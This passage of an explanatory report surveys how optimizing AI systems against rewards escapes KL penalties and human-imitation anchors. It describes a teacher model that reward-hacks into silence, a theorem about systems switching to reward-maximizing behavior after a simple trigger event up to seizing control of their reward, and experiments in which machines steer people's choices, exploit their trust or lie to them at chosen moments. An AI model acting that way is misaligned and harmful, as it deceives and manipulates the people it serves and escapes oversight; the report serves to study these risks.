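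In the cap of n × p, p therefore has to be the rate at which the language model writes something, which may be far higher than the rate at which people do. Suppose a fundraiser who knows the charity would never promise donors a tax refund that doesn't exist, but the language model does so in one draft in 500. If the reward model scores letters with this promise highest, best-of-16 makes it in about 3% of letters and best-of-1,000 in about 86%. Choosing from an archive of the charity's own letters would avoid the promise, but the archive would have no letter about last week's flood.

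## A language model penalized for departing from human text

Best-of-n selects from a language model's drafts without changing the model. Developers can also use the scores to retrain the model, so that even a single draft is likely to score well. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a reward model or some other test rates them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model may regularly write things it would almost never have written at the start.

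To limit this drift, developers often penalize the model for departing from a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning. The reference model learned to predict human text, so staying close to it should keep the trained model's output similar to what people write. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual goal as maximizing the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The training program calculates the penalty for each token, which is a word or part of a word, while the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

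As with Meta's Diplomacy agents, training ideally produces a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e raised to its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model writes a certain manipulative letter once in a million drafts, β is 0.1, and all other letters earn the same reward. The trained model writes the manipulative letter about 2.2% of the time if it earns one point more than the others, and 99.8% of the time if it earns two points more. A penalty that seems strong enough in early tests can therefore fail once the model finds an answer with a much higher reward.

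### An average budget and a cap on each behavior

Designers can avoid this problem by setting a KL budget, a total divergence that the model may not exceed, however high the reward. A budget of 10 nats, the divergence that results from always picking the same one of about 22,000 equally likely options, still allows a huge change in one rare behavior because it limits only an average.

If the reference model writes the manipulative letter once in a million drafts, writing it a fraction p of the time costs

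p × ln(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.999999)

nats. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general version of this formula, which separates the cost of behaving badly more often from the cost of changing which good or bad things the model does. A model that wants to stay cheap in KL terms can leave those other proportions alone. With p at 0.76 the cost is about 10 nats, so the budget allows the model to write the letter about 76% of the time.

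A quantilizer instead limits how many times more likely any letter can become than it was under the reference model. If that limit is e¹⁰ (about 22,000), the manipulative letter can come up at most 2.2% of the time. The difference between the penalty and the quantilizer grows as the behavior gets rarer.

| How often the reference model does it | Most often under a 10-nat budget | Most often under a cap of e¹⁰ |
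|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | every time | every time |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1 in 45 million |

If a behavior is 1,000 times rarer in human text, the penalty for each occurrence rises by only 6.9 nats, and the average weights that penalty by how often the behavior occurs. Any system that meets the cap also stays within the 10-nat limit on the average, but a system within that limit can exceed the cap by a factor of billions.

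Developers use KL divergence partly because it is easy to estimate. The training program needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens the trained model wrote. Some other measures would also be worse. Total variation distance, for instance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let a system spend 10% of its time doing something no person ever does, whereas any limit on KL divergence would forbid this because the divergence would be infinite. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

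### The gap between a person and a model of that person

In practice, the reference model never imitates people perfectly. Suppose a fundraiser would never threaten to publish a donor's name, but a model of her makes this threat in one of every 1,000 letters. A system that behaves exactly like the model has zero KL divergence from it. The fundraiser's divergence from the model is tiny, about 0.001 nats. Yet the system's divergence from the fundraiser is infinite, because it sometimes does something she never does.

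The way developers train imitators makes this kind of gap likely. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people do, because those things turn up in the data, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things people never do. This is sensible for ordinary prediction, since a model that has seen only 10,000 letters shouldn't assign zero probability to a threat in the next one. But reinforcement learning can multiply that small probability.

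An imitator's predictions can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment with imitators that performed at 60% of the best possible level and differed only in how widely they spread their predictions. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL penalty became very large, training became unstable and performance suffered. The imitator therefore has to rule out enough to make the penalty safe, but not so much that the penalty becomes unusable.

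### Why a careful imitator cannot rule out strange behavior

Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which predicts what the trusted people will do by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe their behavior. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. As the imitator observes people's actions, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted those actions well. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

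Suppose one of the programs accurately describes how the charity's fundraiser writes. Another writes as she does until the charity first receives a donation from Antarctica, then does whatever earns the most reward. The two programs make identical predictions until that donation arrives, so her past letters provide no evidence for one over the other. The second program is only a few instructions longer.

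If those instructions take 30 bits, the strange program keeps about a billionth of the ordinary one's weight. Every other program also has a strange version, so the strange versions together keep at least about a billionth of the total weight. So when the donation from Antarctica arrives, the imitator must give at least that much probability to the reward-maximizing behavior. A system that permanently switches to this behavior has a total KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it runs.

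The general theorem shows that when any event happens for the first time, the system can then get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward. The KL divergence from the imitator that this requires is at most the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a small constant. A higher target can take more bits to describe. The result doesn't depend on how well the trusted people behaved. Before the event, the system can copy the imitator exactly and save all of the KL divergence it is allowed.

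Cohen and colleagues worry most about a very capable system that could earn nearly the maximum reward only by taking control of how people reward it. To prevent this, the designers would need a budget too small to allow near-maximal reward. The theorem doesn't show that any present system could find such a plan. Cohen and colleagues also don't calculate the number of bits for a real language model.

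The proof limits how much more likely each sequence of actions can become, not just the average, but this helps only if the limit is low. A quantilizer that could make sequences a billion times more likely would have the same weakness. A 0.01-quantilizer can make them at most 100 times more likely, so it would still keep the behavior extremely rare.

More training data makes little difference. An event that has already happened can no longer serve as the trigger, but another simple event is nearly always still to come. A system whose imitator learned from a million letters could wait for letter number 2²⁰, and one whose imitator learned from a trillion could wait for letter number 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 in binary takes one more digit than writing 20, so a million times as much data makes this trigger only about one bit longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest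 event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, to play a student in a written conversation. A second system, which started from Mixtral's predictions and learned by reinforcement, played the teacher. Each time the student replied, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

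Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty for each token. Either the teacher found a strategy with such a high reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. So they built the teacher so that it could not exceed a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They made three training runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

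Teachers trained with this reward drifted toward empty replies, not the encouragement or flattery one might expect. When the student also said nothing, the program rated the silence as neutral, which earned 0.5 points. Empty replies take up little space, and 20 of them earn 10 points, while two warm replies might earn 1.9 in total.

The teacher with 20 nats used much of its allowance in the first few replies to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Staying silent after that used almost none of it, because Mixtral also predicts that a conversation in which nobody has spoken for several turns will continue that way. This teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used almost all its allowance to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

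Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Plain Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

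More selection therefore made the teaching worse, even though both budgets kept the teacher fairly close to Mixtral. No human judges took part, but few people would dispute that it is bad teaching to respond to "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly behaves like this. If they are right, the teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict. A ratio cap might not have prevented this either. If Mixtral itself produces such a conversation at least once in 22,000 attempts, a cap of e¹⁰ would allow the teacher to behave this way in every conversation.

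Cohen and colleagues also retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the longer conversations should have looked more normal if the average per token determined behavior. Most of the divergence occurs at the beginning, so a longer conversation gives the teacher more time after the switch. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token, because even a large total would look small when averaged over a long conversation.

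Cohen and colleagues caution that Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and that both it and the training method are too weak to produce the failure in the theorem. The experiment supports the idea that an imitator gives some probability to simple behavior that people wouldn't show, and that reinforcement learning can amplify that behavior. It doesn't test whether strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple in general. Silence would be simple under any reward, and it happened to score well under this one. The result also comes from one language model, one task and a crude reward that the researchers expected to fail if a system maximized it. Still, it may help explain why answers in OpenAI's experiments got worse at only moderate KL divergences.

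*ARMOR* (2026) describes a related problem in training models for mathematics. Even with a KL penalty, a model can collapse onto a few patterns that earn high rewards, and late in training its reward may keep rising while its accuracy on new problems falls sharply.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how the trusted person behaves, and for each action it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives.

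Suppose three explanations of the fundraiser are still plausible.

| | Polite letter | Blunt letter | Threatening letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Explanation B | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Explanation C | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 25% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to only 85%, so in the other 15% of cases it asks the fundraiser what to do instead of acting. The more the explanations disagree, the more often it asks.

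Under ordinary Bayesian averaging, explanation C would give the threatening letter some probability, which an optimizer could amplify. Under the pessimistic rule, a strange explanation can make the imitator more cautious but can't add to the actions it might take. The rule also protects against the program that changes its behavior after a donation from Antarctica, as long as the true description of the fundraiser is among the plausible ones.

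If the true description of the fundraiser is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the fundraiser, which is the limit the designers wanted. If she would never do something, a system with finite divergence from the imitator will never do it either. The designers can bring the probability that the true description always stays in the set as close to certainty as they like, but this means keeping more descriptions and asking for help more often.

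The imitator asks less often as it learns. If the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite, but this still allows many requests. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. People would have to remain available, perhaps at inconvenient moments, and the system might have to stop and wait for them.

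The result for the imitator also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the person or the machine chooses it. This assumption might not hold for letters if donors react differently when they know that a machine chose the letter.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows how to build this imitator. The exact version would need far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained on this principle. Developers could train several models and have the system ask for help when they disagree, but the models might all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless developers have a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

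Even a working version would limit what the system could achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance, below the best that an unrestricted system could reach. Like the quantilizer's bound, the guarantee also offers little protection against flattery and other common human tricks.

### Whether human behavior is the right thing to stay near

A commenter under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't do. Another replied that if designers can tell what deserves a reward in a new situation, they can probably also tell what normal behavior would be there. But a person could confidently reward a cure for malaria, to use an example from a third comment, even if the steps toward it were nothing a person would have done. The penalty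 may then discourage the only steps that work.

The same discussion compares the silent teacher to the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, since in both cases a search finds something harmful within a small permitted distance. One suggestion was to apply the penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its individual words, so that an odd conversation would stand out even if each word looked normal. But if the same method summarizes both models' texts, the summaries can't diverge more than the texts did, so a system within 10 nats of Mixtral would also pass a 10-nat test on summaries. The test would help only if it were stricter or compared the summaries with those of real human conversations.

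A commenter in another online discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, thinks the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could write long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat. This would be another case of composition. The KL divergence can be measured over the whole text, but the model may need only a few unusual words to begin a passage that the reference model would then continue in the same way.

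The original post in that discussion is more optimistic. It suggests that language models find bizarre ways to score well less often than the game-playing systems of the 2010s did, possibly in part because their training changes behavior in small steps. Its author adds that a small change in the probabilities of actions can still cause a large change in outcomes, which is what designers really care about.

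### What developers use now

Not all cutting-edge language models are now trained with a KL penalty toward a model that predicts text, though Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all were. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, calls leaving out the penalty a common practice and reports that doing so gave training more freedom without causing instability or over-optimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still includes the penalty in its training formula but varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results.

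Mathematics is a natural place to drop the penalty. A program can check a final answer against the correct one, so the score is harder to fool than a reward model's guess about what people like, and developers may want the model to find unusual routes to the right answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that removing the penalty is riskier when a reward model or another language model does the scoring. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a system can safely do without the penalty when its reward depends on people's reactions.

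*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a project to train a model for science and mathematics problems, reports that the project dropped the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the penalty itself as a "last-resort hedge", since it limits how far a model can follow a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward.

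Training without a KL term can also fail. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a common training method collapsed without one when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. That term kept training stable, but it would not have kept the model human-like, because it compared the model with a recent version of itself rather than with a model of human text.

The same distinction applies to clipping, a standard technique that limits how much each update can change the model. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that clipping can limit the KL divergence between successive versions even without an explicit penalty, but small changes still add up. If each update can raise a word's probability by at most 20%, 55 updates can make the word more than 22,000 times as likely.

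Other methods keep a penalty but move the reference. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained image generators and regularly replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, because a fixed reference increasingly held back learning. They also applied the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the main reward model most overrated compared with two other reward models. In their tests, this was enough to prevent the generators from exploiting the reward, for example by drawing readable signs in otherwise noisy and unrealistic pictures. However, a moving reference sets no lasting limit. If a behavior could become 100 times as common between replacements, three rounds could take it from one output in a million to every output.

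Ackermann and colleagues replace the penalty with one that steers training away from places where a small change to the model would change the reward sharply. They argue that such places often reflect a quirk in the scoring. In one test, they trained a small model to solve school math problems, with another language model judging its answers. The small model's true accuracy kept improving with the new penalty, but collapsed without it as the model learned to fool the judge. The method doesn't require the answers to resemble human ones, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it can prevent errors that stay the same over a wide range of answers.

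Developers can also mix ordinary text prediction into reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares this with a KL penalty in training for mathematics. Mixing in text prediction made the model better at predicting held-out text than it was before this training, without the large loss in mathematical performance that came with a strong penalty. The penalty did better on some coding tests. But training on text prediction preserves a model's knowledge of what people write, and a model can have that knowledge without behaving as people do.

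DeepSeek's later V4 models use KL divergence for a different purpose, to combine the abilities of separate specialist models in one model. DeepSeek first trained the specialists with reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, there were more than ten specialists, and the final model learned by reducing its KL divergence from them on text it had written itself. This keeps the final model close to the specialists, however far reinforcement learning has moved them from human text.

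## An experiment that steers people with two buttons and a fixed reward budget

Even a language model that stays close to human text has countless sentences to choose from. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how well a machine can steer people without words. A person chooses between two buttons on a screen 100 times. After each press, a smiley face appears if the person has won a cent, and a sad face if they haven't. The machine's goal is to get the person to press one button, the target, as often as possible.

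Before each press, the machine picks one of four options: a reward on the left button, the right button, both or neither. It can't change this choice after the press. The person learns only whether the button they pressed gave a reward. The machine must also assign exactly 25 rewards to each button over the 100 trials, so it can't reward the target button every time and never reward the other.

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to assign the rewards in advance, or roughly 2¹⁵⁵. The machine has at most two bits of choice in a single trial, but about 155 bits over the whole schedule. An inspector checking one trial at a time would find nothing wrong, as with the individually harmless answers that an oracle could combine.

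### Practicing on a model of people

Training the machine by trial and error on real people would have required far too many of them, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for people. It learned from the choices of 484 people who had done the task with no machine trying to steer them. It predicted a person's next button press from their earlier presses and rewards. The network was tiny, with ten units for its memory of what had happened so far.

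They then trained a second network, the adversary, against the first. The adversary's inputs were the first network's memory, its prediction for the next press, the trial number and how many rewards each button had received. It earned a point whenever the simulated person pressed the target button. Because it was trained to maximize its total over all 100 trials, it could learn to give up a press now to gain several later.

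Finally, 157 new people did the task online. The first network kept track of each person's presses, and the adversary used that record to assign the next rewards. People pressed the target button 70% of the time, although both buttons had the same number of rewards and a person with no preference would press each 50% of the time.

The adversary did better against simulated people, who pressed the target button 76.4% of the time. Some drop with real people is unsurprising, since the simulation was a proxy for them. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. The adversary may also have led the simulation into situations that were rare in its training data, where its predictions would be worse.

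The adversary's success depended heavily on having the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each button and usually picks the button with the higher estimate. They then swapped the two adversaries' opponents. The table gives the share of simulated presses that were on the target.

| Adversary trained against | Tested on a model of Q-learning | Tested on a model of people |
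|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

### How the machine hid the other button's rewards

The adversary mostly assigned rewards to the other button when the person was unlikely to press it. If there is a 10% chance that someone will press that button, a reward there has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. When it does go unnoticed, the adversary has used one of the 25 rewards it has to give, and the person still has no evidence that the other button gives rewards.

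In one simulated game, the adversary began by rewarding presses of the target button many times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only now and then, which kept them pressing it and saved rewards for later. When they switched to the other button, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. In another game, the simulated person tended to try the other button, win nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other button just after they had left it.

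The steering depends on the machine being scored on later presses. A reward can't affect the press on its own trial, because the person learns of it only after pressing. If the designers had scored the machine on each press separately, similar to Armstrong's single-answer condition, no reward assignment would have scored better than another.

Steering would also be harder for a quantilizer that drew whole schedules at random. Only about one random schedule in 2.4 × 10²³ puts all 25 of the target's rewards in the first 25 trials, and a 0.01-quantilizer could make such schedules at most 100 times more common.

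### Causing mistakes and winning trust

In a second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. They had to hold back on 35 of the 350 trials. The machine could choose only the order of the trials, which left about 2¹⁶⁰ possibilities, and it got no information about how the person was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their model of people on 770 participants and tested the machine on 139 others. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

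The machine put more of the hold-back trials toward the end, when people were more likely to make errors. It couldn't put them all there, because people would then need to stay alert for only a short stretch. The effect was small, and Dezfouli and colleagues included only people who made fewer than 32 errors. But the result shows that a machine can do some harm with a model of people in general, even if it can't watch the person it is dealing with.

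The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units, each worth a cent, and invested as many as they liked with the machine. The investment tripled, and the machine could then return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. Ten choices among five options carry about 23 bits of information, less than two words chosen freely from a dictionary of 20,000.

Dezfouli and colleagues built the model of people from data on 232 participants whose partner had returned random shares. They used it to train one machine to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings. They tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155.

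The selfish machine earned significantly more than the fair one or a partner that returned random shares. It returned a lot at first, especially to people who had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The fair machine ended with a significantly smaller gap between the players than either of the others. To equalize earnings, it needed people to trust it with large enough investments. If someone invests 10 units, the partner receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each player with 20. But if they invest only four, they keep 16 and the partner receives 12, so the partner is behind even if it returns nothing. The machine therefore repaid generously early on to encourage larger investments, which it could then divide evenly.

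Both machines had the same five options and the same model of people. Limiting the options did not determine whether the machine used people's trust for or against their interests.

### A competition to design the best schedule

The two-button task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had announced a year earlier in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, to test whether mathematical models would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. One rule of thumb is that first impressions last, which suggests putting the target button's rewards at the start and the other button's at the end. With a mathematical model, a designer can instead search for the schedule that the model predicts will work best.

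Dan and Loewenstein first compared the two approaches on a simulated Q-learner. The first-impressions schedule, a rule of thumb, got it to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule designed with the correct model got 64%, and one designed for a different model, CATIE, got 53%. Adaptive schedules, which responded to the learner's choices, got 70% with the correct model and 52% with the wrong one. The model-based schedules therefore did better than the rule of thumb only when the model was correct.

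The competition involved 3,521 people. The organizers assigned each person to one entry, with more people going to the entries that were doing well. The entries included fixed schedules and programs that adapted to the person. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that a model-based approach was the most successful.

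According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE, which Plonsky had designed with Ido Erev. CATIE combines several tendencies, including following trends, sticking with earlier choices and exploring. The CATIE schedule clearly beat those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that RaCaS, their adaptive program based on a psychological idea, beat every other entry of either kind. People facing it chose the target 69.8% of the time. This result is compatible with the organizers' conclusion if that conclusion is about fixed schedules, the track their earlier preprint described. The differences that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the best fixed schedule reached about 65%.

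Even among fixed schedules, the mathematical model had only a small advantage over the best intuition. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, reports that the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, not significantly different from the winner's result. The team's schedule put the target's rewards early and hid many of the other button's rewards right after a win, on the theory that people seldom switch right after a reward.

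RaCaS gives people a pattern to discover. At first, every second press of the target button earns a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth, before rewards become more frequent again. Pressing the other button interrupts the pattern, which resumes only after the person returns to the target. The other button gives a reward only when the target would also have given one, or near the end. People who occasionally try it therefore often get nothing and conclude that it is the worse choice.

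This cost them a little money. People facing RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from pressing at random. Those who split their presses fairly evenly won 28, while the rest won 24.6.

RaCaS did about as well as Dezfouli's adversary without using a neural network to predict choices. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that a machine doesn't always need a detailed model of a person to steer them. One good idea about what people like and a record of their recent choices may be enough.

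### Detecting a schedule that steers people

Anyone who could see the rewards that RaCaS assigned to both buttons would quickly notice that, oddly, the other button is hardly ever the only one with a reward until near the end. The person pressing the buttons can't see this pattern because they see only the results of the presses they make. An outside auditor may not have the missing results either.

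George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, propose looking for signs of steering in people's behavior instead. They fit a network with only four units to a record of someone's choices and examine its fixed points, the levels at which its predictions settle if the same thing keeps happening. For example, the network might show how likely someone is to keep pressing a button that never gives a reward.

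In the two-button task, the fixed point after no reward rose from −0.24 to 1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If these figures are log-odds, as they appear to be, the chance of pressing the same unrewarded button again rose from about 44% to about 75%. George and colleagues found no significant change in the fixed points after a reward. This fits the adversary's tactics, since it has to keep people pressing the target button through long stretches without reward.

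The audit would calculate this fixed point for each user and flag those outside the normal range. George and colleagues also found that people's fixed points before steering predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. Both a service trying to protect vulnerable people and a manipulator could use this measurement to find them.

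The method needs a normal range from people whom nobody is steering, which may be hard to get for a service that adapts to all its users. An unusual result also wouldn't show whether the steering was harmful, because a machine that encourages people to trust a fair partner might change their behavior as much as one that cheats them.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) warns that a network like the small one here can predict people's choices well without showing how they made them. If researchers removed the rewards from a network's input and it predicted almost as well, they might conclude that people paid little attention to rewards. But the people's earlier choices could already reflect the rewards they had received. An alarm might still work if the measurement reliably separates steered people from others, but the alarm would be weaker evidence about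 what had happened in their minds.

### How much this says about ordinary life

The tasks were artificial and the stakes were tiny. In the two-button task, participants received 40 cents plus a cent for each reward. They had no reason to prefer either button and no other information about which one paid. Steering someone who doesn't care which button they press is much easier than changing a vote or a belief, and none of these experiments tried to change either.

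Attempts to influence people in ordinary settings also have a poor record. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of "nudges", small changes in how people encounter a choice, which found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that their controlled conditions may not reflect real decisions, but they think a better-tuned program could have a larger effect.

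An experiment with an AI adviser is somewhat closer to real life. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three people answer trivia questions with an AI's help. In each of 25 rounds, the team members discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

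For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose between a right and a wrong answer in most rounds, using a model of how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it sided with the team member with the best record if that person was also wrong. Teams scored significantly lower when the AI used a neural network to predict their trust. When it used a simpler psychological model, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

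People learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done much of the damage. Unlike the button machine, the AI had no fixed quota of right and wrong answers, so some of the damage may have come from more frequent errors rather than well-timed ones. The attack also relied on everyone learning the correct answer after each round, so Musaffar and colleagues believe it would be largely ineffective in real-world settings.

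Given these limits, we can't safely assume that a machine could sway important decisions as easily as button presses. But the machine also worked under constraints that many real systems don't have. It had only 100 trials with each person, it had to reward both choices equally, and it couldn't use words. Without the equal budget, it could have rewarded only the target choice, though nobody measured how much more effective that would have been.

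A machine can influence people's behavior with only a few options if it makes many small choices and can predict how people will react to them. Designers who restrict a system to a few harmless options therefore also have to consider how many times it chooses, what information it has about the person, and whether its score depends on what the person does later.

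## Choosing among headlines and political messages that people wrote

Publishers and political campaigns already use systems that choose which human-written messages to show readers. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually large record of such choices, containing 32,487 tests that the news site Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015.

For each article, Upworthy's editors wrote several packages, each with a headline, a picture and sometimes a short description. When a browser requested a page, the site's software picked one at random and recorded whether the reader clicked on it. Editors watched the counts, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and chose one package for the whole site, sometimes one that hadn't won. In total, the software made about 538 million random assignments, and readers clicked 8.2 million times.

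### What two bits of selection buy

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests. Each compared 4.31 headlines on average, so picking the winner took about 2.1 bits of selection. Before testing, editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and choose only the most promising to test. Going from 25 headlines to one takes about 4.6 bits, and more than half of that came from the editors' judgment.

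Robertson and colleagues print four example tests in which the winning headline's click rate was 21%, 28%, 29% and 63% above the test's average. These relative gains were large, but the click rates were low. In the test about cannabis, which had the 29% gain, 0.94% of readers clicked on the winner and 0.73% on the average headline, a difference of about two clicks per 1,000 views.

Some of the gain was also luck, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. The study's headlines averaged about 52 clicks each. If four equally good headlines each have an expected 52 clicks, chance alone will put the top one about 14% above the average.

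Robertson and colleagues found that in a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, while words expressing joy and, unexpectedly, fear reduced them. Words expressing anger had no clear effect. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word brings in about three extra clicks per 10,000 views, so negativity can explain only a little of the winners' lead in the four examples. But the effect recurs across stories, so selecting headlines by clicks slightly favored gloomier ones, even though Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet.

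In their *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias and colleagues report that 7,004 tests, or 22%, may not have assigned packages randomly. Between June 2013 and January 2014, the system that stored copies of busy pages was probably serving only one package at a time. In a notice, the Upworthy Research Archive (2024) discourages people from using those tests to study cause and effect. Robertson and colleagues published their results before the notice appeared, and their data cover the same months. The fault probably added more noise than bias, since there is no obvious reason why gloomy headlines would have been shown when readers were keener to click. Still, someone should repeat the analysis without those tests.

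People also changed the options in response to the selector. Editors who didn't like a result could write new packages and test again, and other publishers copied the headline styles that won. In 2015, one of Upworthy's founders apologized for having "kind of" broken the internet, and Facebook later made headlines in that style less visible. Click rates fell over the life of the site, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers may have gotten used to the style.

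Political campaigns select about as strongly. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) studied 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people. That is about four ads per experiment, which is again about two bits of selection. The differences in how well the ads persuaded people were small but large enough to matter, and common theories of persuasion did little to help predict which ads would work. Campaigns therefore gain something by testing, and those that can afford to show the winning ad to millions of people gain the most.

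### Matching existing ads to people

A headline test picks one headline for everybody. A campaign can also give each person a different message, either by writing one to suit them, which Harukawa (2021) calls tailoring, or by picking one that already exists, which is targeting. An AI limited to human-made options can only target messages, not tailor them.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested ad targeting in an experiment published in 2023. MIT News' *Study*, an account from the university that led the work, describes two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 Americans saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads about it. The ads either supported an immigration bill or opposed a universal basic income. The results showed which ad worked best overall, and a machine learning model used them to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person.

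In the second phase, more than 5,000 new people saw the best overall ad, a random ad, the ad the model picked for them, or only the basic information. The model used between one and four traits of each person, such as their age, party or ideology. Ads it picked using a single trait were 70% more effective than the best overall ad, and using more traits did not make them more effective.

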